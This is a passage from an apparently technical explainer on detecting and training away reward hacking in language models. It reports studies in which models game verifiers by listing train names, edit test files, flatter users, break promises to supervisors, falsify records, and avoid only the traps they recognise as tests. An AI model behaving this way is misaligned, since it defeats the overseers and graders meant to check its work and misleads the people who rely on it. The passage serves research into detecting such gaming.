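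Helff and colleagues also conclude from GPT-5 mini's results that models take shortcuts more often as they spend more effort on reasoning. The group's later results, in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, don't support a steady rise.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
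| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All four models produced more shortcuts at medium effort than at low effort, but three of them produced fewer at high effort. More reasoning may help a model notice that a list would pass, and still more may help it find the real rule. That would explain why GPT-OSS 120B passed both checks on 55% of problems at medium effort and 67.5% at high effort. The explanation fits nano less well, since nano's score rose only from 47% to 51%.

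### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. Most of their comparisons can't establish this, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models, and the paper marks all of their training as presumed.

The OLMo models are more informative because their developer, the research institute Ai2, documents their training. OLMo-3 32B was trained with RLVR and produced no shortcuts. According to the release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 then continued the same training run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to make OLMo-3.1. That model produced 13 shortcuts. If the two models were equally prone to shortcuts, a split as uneven as 13 to 0 would occur about once in 4,000 times.

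The longer training also reduced the share of the easiest problems solved, from 99% for OLMo-3 to 81% for OLMo-3.1, so the 13 shortcuts may be part of a more general decline on this benchmark. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following and general quality. If none of those tasks involved finding rules from examples, the habit of listing must have carried over from something else.

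Ministral is a weaker comparison than GPT-4o. Helff and colleagues class it as a reasoning model without RLVR, but *Ministral 3* (2026) describes two trained variants of each size, and Helff and colleagues don't say which they tested. The instruction-following variant had no RLVR. The reasoning variant had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, using questions paired with answers, which is RLVR or something very close to it. The 14B model also had few chances to pass with a shortcut, since a list of trains has to be valid Prolog to pass. About 50% of its answers were valid and 47% were correct, so at most about 3% were valid but wrong. GPT-4o had many more chances, because all its answers were valid and most were wrong, yet it never listed trains.

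The leaderboard makes the general claim harder to defend. As of July 2026, it listed 1,143 shortcuts across 56 combinations of model and effort level. OpenAI's models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS series, produced 1,111 of them, or 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Mini produced none. Developers commonly use RLVR to train reasoning models, so RLVR alone is unlikely to cause the shortcuts. The cause may be something narrower that several OpenAI models shared, such as training problems whose verifiers accepted lists.

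The strongest evidence that RLVR can produce shortcuts comes from two training runs in the same paper that differed only in the verifier. Shortcuts spread under the plain check but not under the check that renamed objects. This fits the narrower explanation that the shortcuts come from the flaw in the verifier rather than from RLVR itself.

### Gaming, or a fallback when no rule turns up?

A model that can't find a rule still has to answer, and it might list the trains because that is all it knows. If so, models should list the trains most often on the problems they can't solve. The table shows the results for the 250 hardest problems.

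| Model | Problems with no real rule found | Shortcuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 248 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 230 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | about 193 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 140 | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano | about 243 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1% |

Failing to find a rule is not enough to make a model list. GPT-4o failed on nearly every problem and GPT-5 on half of them, but together they produced only one shortcut. GPT-5 mini listed more often as it failed less. One plausible explanation is that at low effort, a model submits a wrong rule without detecting the error. With more time, it can test its candidate rules against the trains and, if they fail, look for an answer that passes.

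Helff and colleagues propose that larger models use lists as a deliberate last resort, while smaller ones end up using them because they have a weaker grasp of the task. They couldn't check this because they had no access to GPT-5's reasoning. Anyone can read OLMo-3.1's reasoning, so its 13 shortcuts would be a good place to start checking.

By the definition used here, a list counts as gaming the plain check even if it is also a fallback. A list is as useless an explanation as a wrong rule, but it scores 1 instead of 0. IPT can't show whether the model lists *because* of the score. A tester could investigate this by letting models reply that they found no rule, or by telling them that the trains will be renamed before the check. A model that lists only to earn the score should then stop listing, while one that lists because it has no better answer might continue.

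Models can also name trains simply because they are confused. In the 2025 paper, Helff and colleagues found that about 1% of all answers put a particular object's name where the rule should have a variable. Very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B often made this mistake by copying names from the prompt. None of the answers with this mistake passed even the plain check, so IPT rightly ignores them.

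### A list without names

Some answers pass both checks but explain nothing. For example, a problem might have four trains with one car each, where the hidden rule is that trains with a long car go east.

| Train | Its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | Long, red, with a full wall | East |
| train1 | Long, blue, with a railing | East |
| train2 | Short, red, with a railing | West |
| train3 | Short, green, with a full wall | West |

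A model could answer that a train goes east if it has a red car with a full wall or a blue car with a railing. This describes train0 and train1 by their attributes and fits no other train in the problem. The answer uses no names, so it passes under any renaming. But it still only lists those two trains, and it fails on new ones. For example, it wrongly sends a train with a long green car west and a train with a short red car with a full wall east.

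Every problem in the benchmark has an answer of this kind, which describes each eastbound train in full and joins the descriptions with "or". It always fits the labels because the hidden rule depends only on attributes, so no westbound train can have exactly the same attributes as an eastbound one. Renaming can't rule this answer out, because it tests only whether an answer depends on names.

The easiest tier is partly protected against shortcuts because the generator gives each eastbound train a westbound twin that differs only in the features the hidden rule depends on. Any description that separates the twins must therefore mention at least one of those features. The three harder tiers, where 498 of the 500 shortcuts occurred, have no twins.

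Nobody has counted how many answers in the IPT study were attribute lists, so the "passed both checks" figures are upper limits on the share of real rules. The 2025 paper gives a hint of how common such lists might be. About 20% of all answers had eight or more conditions, and 14% of those, or roughly 3% of all answers, were marked correct. Some of these were probably correct rules written at length, which the plain check accepts even though the prompt asks for the shortest correct rule.

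The obvious remedy is to test each answer on trains the model hasn't seen. The benchmark's generator has access to the hidden rule, so it can produce and label as many as a tester wants. An answer that misclassifies 10% of new trains has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of classifying 20 of them correctly, and a 0.5% chance of classifying 50 correctly.

Failure on new trains doesn't prove gaming, though. With only two trains, one with a red car and one with a blue car, "red cars go east" and "blue cars go west" both fit, but they give different answers for a train with a green car. A model can pick the wrong rule without gaming the checker. A tester would need to compare long answers with short ones that also fit the original trains. If the long answers fail on new trains much more often, they were probably describing the examples rather than stating a general rule.

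### Testing the verifier before training

IPT finds shortcuts in the answers of a finished model. Before training, developers can also look for the flaws that make shortcuts possible. One way is fuzzing, a standard software-testing method in which one program feeds another many unusual inputs and records which ones cause errors.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026), Ray applied fuzzing to verifiers. Ray wrote faulty verifiers for three kinds of task, each with a stricter counterpart, and generated answers designed to fool the faulty ones. One maths verifier, for example, treated the first number in an answer as the final result. If the correct result is 12, it accepts "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15." Any answer that the faulty verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects points to a flaw. Ray then tested which checks helped by adding them to the faulty verifiers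 one at a time.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted at first | Most useful fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Requiring a marked final answer left 28 |
| Calls to software tools | 437 of 500 | Checking the values passed to the tool cut 374 to 187 |
| Short programs | 55 of 100 | Ignoring printed text left 26, and adding hidden tests left none |

The starting rates mean little in themselves, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the answers to exploit them. A simple search that used only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, but that speed also means little, because the search chose from a fixed pool of answers that Ray had stocked with exploits. The order of the fixes is more useful to someone repairing a verifier.

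Ray also ran some of the cases through three open-source tools. Math-verify, a widely used checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so the discrepancy is partly due to different standards. A checker built on the algebra program SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. The third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't read any of them, so its perfect score doesn't show that it can detect faults.

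Invariance tests work on verifiers too, and they don't need a stricter verifier for comparison. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) took 4,990 correct answers to maths problems and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In math-verify's default setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections.

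To find wrong answers that a verifier would accept, which a model could exploit, Xin changed the meaning of correct answers by adding 1 to the number. Three verifiers rejected every such answer. The fourth, a reference design included for comparison, rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, because it tolerated an error of one part in 10,000. Its average error rate of 16% alone would not have revealed this pattern. A model in training would probably gain little from this flaw, because it would still have to get almost the right number.

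Fuzzing shows that an exploit would work, while IPT measures how often a model uses one. A fuzzer that tried a single list of train names would have exposed the flaw in the plain check before any model trained on it. Trying an attribute list would have done the same for the renamed check, but someone would have had to think of each trick first.

Developers can rely less on their own imagination by testing verifiers on answers that models have produced. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the verifiers, and one of the researchers judged 177 answers from the models in training. Of the 101 answers that the verifiers had accepted, 99 were valid. This is reassuring about the answers those models gave at the time, but further training could still make a rare exploit common.

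*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar check that developers can run before training. They sample programs from the untrained model and look for ones that pass the ordinary tests but fail a more thorough set. This check misses any trick the model learns later. A more aggressive search uses capable models as attackers. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models, given only the task descriptions, cheated on 323 of 1,968 tasks for AI agents. The study's researchers then had one model repair the verifiers while another kept trying to break them.

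## Which kinds of gaming survive a rewrite?

Gaming survives a rewrite that leaves the exploited feature in place. Flattery is one example. A user writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my flu. Am I right?" A flattering model agrees, although antibiotics don't work on viruses. If a tester paraphrases the message as "My guess is that antibiotics will get rid of this flu", the model agrees again, because the user's opinion is still there. The model passes the invariance test because its answer didn't change, even though the advice was bad both times.

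A flattering model's answer changes only when the user's opinion does. It agrees with a user who writes, "I think antibiotics will clear up my flu", and also agrees if the user instead writes, "I doubt that antibiotics will clear up my flu". The medical facts are the same in both messages, so a sound model should give the same information. The tester has to compare that information, not just the first word, since the correct reply to "Am I right?" changes from no to yes.

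A rewrite can detect flattery, where a model praises weak work to please its author, only if the rewrite changes who the author is said to be. For example, the tester can present the same poem once as the user's own and once as a stranger's.

Other exploits have no such cue to vary. A faithful paraphrase preserves any false claim, such as the confident claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and any invented citation. Exploits that work equally well after the rewrite are called stable exploits.

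### An experiment on stable exploits

Akter and colleagues measured how often their Evaluator Stress Test (EST) misses such cases. They assembled 150 examples each of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations, and three annotators verified them. The table shows the share each method caught, with format gaming for comparison.

| Kind of gaming | EST alone | Tracking agreement between judge and people | Full detector |
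|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Even 12% to 18% may overstate how well the rewrites detect gaming. If EST's own false alarm rate is close to the full detector's 6.2%, EST would have flagged a third to a half as many answers as it did even if they had all been honest.

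Tracking agreement between the judge's scores and people's ratings works much better because the correlation falls whatever the trick is. The full detector adds only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points to what the tracker catches alone. But the tracker depends on raters to notice the falsehood or look up the citation.

A correlation can also miss gaming that affects every answer equally. If training makes all of a model's answers more flattering and the judge gives each one an extra point, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings doesn't change. Developers with human ratings should therefore also check whether the judge's average score is rising faster than the average human rating.

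### A model that follows its grader

A stable exploit produces a bad answer that somebody could notice, but a reward-seeking model, which chooses its behaviour by predicting what its grader will reward, may not. Where the grader rewards the right thing, this model behaves exactly like a model pursuing the intended goal. Both will do the task well in any wording, so rewording it can't distinguish them. Their behaviour differs only where the grader is flawed or absent.

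In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. They also point out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model can learn a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can do honest work as long as it expects honesty to be rewarded.

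Reading a model's reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit it, two training checkpoints of o3 discussed their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore developed a method that measures behaviour directly, by keeping the task fixed and changing what the model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full.

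The simplest way to do this would be to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt. But a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise the setup as a test. When the researchers tried it on GPT-5.5, the model in one transcript treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user's way. The method instead plants the belief through training:

1. Choose a behaviour with two options that are equally good. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
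2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader, such as the users of AI coding tools or OpenAI's leadership.
3. Describe two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
4. Have a language model turn each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
5. Train one copy of the model on each set of documents, about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per copy.
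6. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers. If they also described AI systems writing comprehensions, the model could simply imitate those systems.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, opponent wants the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, opponent wants f),

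where f is one of the options, here comprehensions, and R is the share of solutions that use it. The table shows what three idealised models would do.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are reversed | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
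| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The opposing authority is essential. Without one, a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that its grader rewards them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early experiments without an opposing authority, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

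The method works like an invariance test. The task and its correct solution stay the same, and a model that follows only what users want should not move towards the grader's new preference. The method also works as a directional test, because the users' preference changes too and a model that follows users should move in the opposite direction. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The model may ignore both the grader and the users, weigh them equally, or have failed to recall the documents during the task.

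### Does the gap measure the right thing?

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please its grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which authority each should favour. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the expected authority. The version trained to please its grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

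The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. On three other sets of tasks, it leaned slightly towards the grader when the user and grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this to its training, which was the least successful of the three. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training did move it towards users. That explanation is plausible, but the sign of the gap alone would still have given the wrong answer on those tasks.

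A harder check used two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to game tests. Redwood rewarded the models for passing programming unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. The table shows the average grader gap on comprehensions, in percentage points, against the three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

| Model | Before training to game tests | After |
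|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, which has nothing to do with comprehensions, so the rise is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than one trick. Before seeing these results, Redwood had also noticed that its version of gpt-oss-120b seemed to have absorbed the training more deeply than its version of Kimi K2.5. This agreement is weak support because it involves only two models.

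### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused training, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They measured each copy's coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

On average, the grader's lead over each of the other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps among the other authorities changed much less. This increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test that involved breaking a promise, but small and mixed on a standard programming benchmark and a set of ethical dilemmas.

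A model might follow its grader on harmless style choices, such as quotation marks and loops, but not on anything that matters, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete its task.

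| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A difference in percentage points can be misleading when rates are close to 0% or 100%, because they have little room to move, so the paper mostly reports differences in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

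For the early checkpoint, Δ is −0.41 − (−1.15) = 0.75, so the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion. For the late checkpoint, Δ is 1.90 − (−2.31) = 4.2, so the odds were about 68 times as high. In a second test, where the model could falsify records to avoid penalties, Δ was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In the 9% condition, the late checkpoint would look very honest in an ordinary evaluation. If a tester reworded the supervisor's request in a hundred ways, the model would probably keep its promise in nearly all of them. But when the same model had a different belief about its grader, it usually broke the promise.

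### How far to trust these results

The researchers want to draw conclusions about the original model, but planting a belief changes it. As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing two copies cancels out effects they share, but the researchers did not check broadly for other changes in behaviour.

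The grader's documents might also have been more believable than the others, because an automatic grader that rewards double quotes is easier to imagine than a company's leadership that insists on them. This could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, since all the checkpoints learned from the same documents.

The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints had learned the documents better. The gaps between other authorities changed little, which is some evidence against this. It is not decisive, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would have a gap near zero however well it knew the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the rise.

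The trend comes from a single training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, let alone the strongest models of December 2026. The tasks were also mostly short. In more complicated settings, models often failed to use the planted information, even when they could repeat it if asked directly.

A small gap in a new model would be weak reassurance, because a poor set of documents would produce a small gap in any model, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the belief and hide the preference that the test is meant to detect.

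### Models that recognise a test

Many models already suspect that they are being tested. Suppose a coding agent finds an unprotected answer file in its working folder, recognises it as planted and leaves it alone. If a tester rewords the instructions, renames the folder and reorders the files, the agent will still leave the file alone, because the file still looks planted. The consistent result doesn't show how the agent would behave with an answer file that wasn't planted.

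Suspicion of this kind can grow without anyone training for it. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports how often o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in such a test. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, which included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, it stayed at zero, so the model was not making the remark everywhere.

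Much higher rates are now possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or changing what it does. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

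A falling rate isn't necessarily good news either. In the test with falsified records, o3's reasoning mentioned oversight or grading from outside the scenario in 54.9% of cases late in its capabilities training and in 2.7% at release. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about being watched.

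A tester can also vary the cues that suggest a task is a test. Telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark is a meaning-preserving rewrite, because it doesn't change the task or its correct solution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents.

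| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An ordinary paraphrase would not have exposed this difference. The result covers one task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other planted traps, but it did cheat on a standard programming benchmark with an accidental scoring flaw. We would expect this pattern from a model that avoids traps it can recognise.

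This kind of rewrite becomes less useful as models more often treat prompts as tests. If a model already treats the original prompt as a test, the extra line won't change its behaviour. The small change in Fable 5.1's behaviour could therefore mean either that being tested has little effect on how it behaves or that it was already treating the original prompt as a test.

How a model interprets a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well for show. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

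Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. This fits peralice's result better than it first appears, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measured behaviour. It also fits reward-seeking, since knowing a test's purpose helps a model work out what will be rewarded. But an honest model can also do better when a confusing task is explained, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were reward-seeking or honest.

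### Measuring how early the reward is available

Some methods look for gaming without rewriting anything. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which is based on the idea that models exploit a loophole when it is easier than the task. A model has to do most of its reasoning before it can give the right answer to a problem it must solve, but it could give a leaked answer almost immediately, even if it then writes out convincing algebra.

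TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer at once, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Two invented cases show the difference:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
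| Model that copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

An answer counts as gamed if its score is above the model's average before reinforcement learning. This threshold requires no human labels, but it assumes that the model wasn't already gaming at that stage.

The experimenters planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained small Qwen2.5 models on them. In one set of maths problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. Models trained with that verifier reasoned normally and then added a minus sign to the result, which a reader could easily mistake for a careless error. TRACE detected them because they gave negative answers no matter where their reasoning was cut off.

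For comparison, a much larger language model checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating. The table gives F1 scores for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on tasks with leaked answers.

| Task | TRACE | Larger model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The experimenters identified which maths answers were gamed by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. This rewriting test targets exactly the right cue, but they could run it only because they had planted the leak. TRACE can be used without knowing the cue, and can help find it. When the experimenters sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score and had a language model compare them, the language model correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

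TRACE can also give a high score to a model that isn't exploiting anything. This can happen when the model can guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice test, or when it keeps writing long after it has solved an easy problem. Flattery would be hard to separate from honest agreement because both answers are available from the start. Wang and colleagues expect that if developers penalised high scores in training, models would learn to exploit loopholes only after reasoning at full length, though nobody has tested this.

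### Using language models as detectors

A simpler approach is to show a language model the whole transcript and have it estimate the probability that the behaviour was gaming. *RH-Detect*, the benchmark released in October 2026, tested this on 5,021 examples with six inexpensive models, none of them specially trained for the task. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A false alarm here is an honest example that the model rated more than about 50% likely to be gaming.

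| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% |

Grok's figures exclude one of the six sources of examples. The best results are impressive for cheap models, but if only 1% of answers were gamed, fewer than a third of the answers flagged would actually be gamed, even with Gemini.

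The detectors did worse on the examples closest to how people now use AI agents. On two datasets of long transcripts in which agents used software tools, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets. Their recall, the share of gamed cases they caught, was 25 to 28 points lower. The two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

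Like AI judges, detectors that read transcripts are affected by presentation. Removing the agent's reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a small Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested on fewer examples, from 0.977 to 0.950. A developer therefore has to test a detector on transcripts in the format it will receive.

The main results don't cover flattery, because *RH-Detect* includes it only as multiple-choice questions, and the six detectors judged only free-form answers. The small Qwen model scored 0.587 on the multiple-choice questions, which also cover other behaviours. This was barely better than guessing. Training it on free-form examples of gaming lowered the score to 0.445. Training it on the multiple-choice questions raised the score to 0.999, but that model scored only 0.492 on free-form answers. It had evidently learned to recognise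 gaming only in the format it was trained on.

TRACE and transcript detectors tend to miss different kinds of gaming. A transcript detector relies on visible signs, and a model that hides a copied answer behind plausible algebra may leave none. TRACE relies on the exploit being quick, so it may miss an agent that spends an hour working out how to rewrite its tests, but much of that work has to appear in the transcript. In the maths experiments, when the leaked answer was disguised as a sum such as 3×3+3, the model had to work it out in writing, and the larger model reading its reasoning caught the gaming more often.

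Neither method would flag a reward-seeking model whose grader rewards good work, because the model needs its full reasoning to earn the reward and its transcript shows only good work.

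## What happens when models are trained to be stable under rewrites?

Training for stability under a rewrite usually works, and the stability often extends to similar rewrites. This training doesn't always make the model better at the task, because an exploit that the rewrites don't remove can still earn a high score. Developers can build this stability into the verifier, the reward model or the model itself.

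### A verifier that renames objects

The verifier is the simplest place to start because it is a program and needs no training. For the train problems, developers can reward an answer only if it still passes after the trains and cars are renamed. Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded using the plain check and the other using the renamed check. Throughout training, they scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum score of 10.

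When the plain check was the reward, the plain and renamed scores rose together until about step 250. The plain score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, that gap means about 35% of answers passed only because they named particular trains or cars. When the renamed check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

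This is good evidence that the flaw in the plain check caused the gaming, though the size of the gap could vary between runs. Repeated runs with the same settings produced very different amounts of gaming in the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues.

The near-zero gap doesn't show that the second model was better at finding rules. Naming trains earned that model no reward, so training didn't encourage it to do so. A model that found no rules would also have a gap of zero, and so would one that listed the eastbound trains by their attributes. A fairer comparison would test both models' rules on new trains, which Helff and colleagues don't report. The levelling off in the first run is more informative, because the renamed check wasn't the reward there. It suggests the model stopped getting better at finding rules once it learned to name trains.

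### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

A reward model has to learn stability from examples. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer in a training set that people had rated. They then trained a reward model to minimise the average of

(J(y) − s)² + α(J(y) − J(ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating of answer y, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α sets how much consistency matters. The first term penalises scores that differ from the human rating, and the second penalises scoring the paraphrase differently from the original. In most of their experiments, α was 10.

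With α at 10, consistency can outweigh accuracy. Suppose people rate an answer 7. A reward model that scores the answer 7 and its paraphrase 6 has a loss of 0 + 10 × 1² = 10. One that scores both versions 5 has a loss of 2² + 0 = 4, so training favors the second model, even though its scores are further from the human rating.

The results show such a trade-off. Each cell lists the accuracy of an ordinary reward model, then that of one trained with the penalty.

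| Items | Original wording | After transformation | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On the hard chat items, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy almost in half. Accuracy on the transformed items rose by 3.6 points, but accuracy on the original items fell by 4.2, which accounts for more than half of the reduction. On the safety items, the penalised model was less accurate on both versions, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell further on the originals. The size of the drop is therefore a misleading measure of success on its own.

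Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the transformed items a better guide to quality, because a reward model can do well on the originals by relying on cues such as the boxes around correct mathematical answers. This defence is reasonable for three of the four groups, but not for safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that the safety results were worse because the training data contained no safety examples, but accuracy on transformed code and mathematics items improved even though the data contained no examples of those either.

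The penalty also helped with transformations it wasn't trained on. On hard chat, the average drop from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. The correct choice in these items often depends on a subtle difference, which a paraphrase may have blurred.

To test the penalised reward model, Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They also trained a model on answers chosen this way. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, preferred the resulting answers to those obtained with the ordinary reward model up to 59% of the time. This is some evidence that the answers were better, but Llama has biases as a judge, and no people compared the answers.

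### Teaching a reward model which differences matter

The penalty only trains a reward model to ignore what shouldn't affect its score. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, also trains the model to respond to what should. The method adds two kinds of artificial examples to the training data.

For the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, so this is a directional test used as training data.

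The second kind pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless as replies to a question about Roman law, even if one is longer and better formatted. The reward model should therefore learn to ignore length and formatting. This needs no equivalence check, since neither answer has relevant meaning to preserve. Srivastava and colleagues prefer this method to paraphrasing, which can accidentally change an answer's content.

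With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy on hard chat from 63.6% to 72.3%. It also did better than the comparison methods on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations. Unlike the reward model trained with the penalty, it didn't lose accuracy on the original items overall. But the two studies used different training data and starting models, so the difference may not come entirely from the method.

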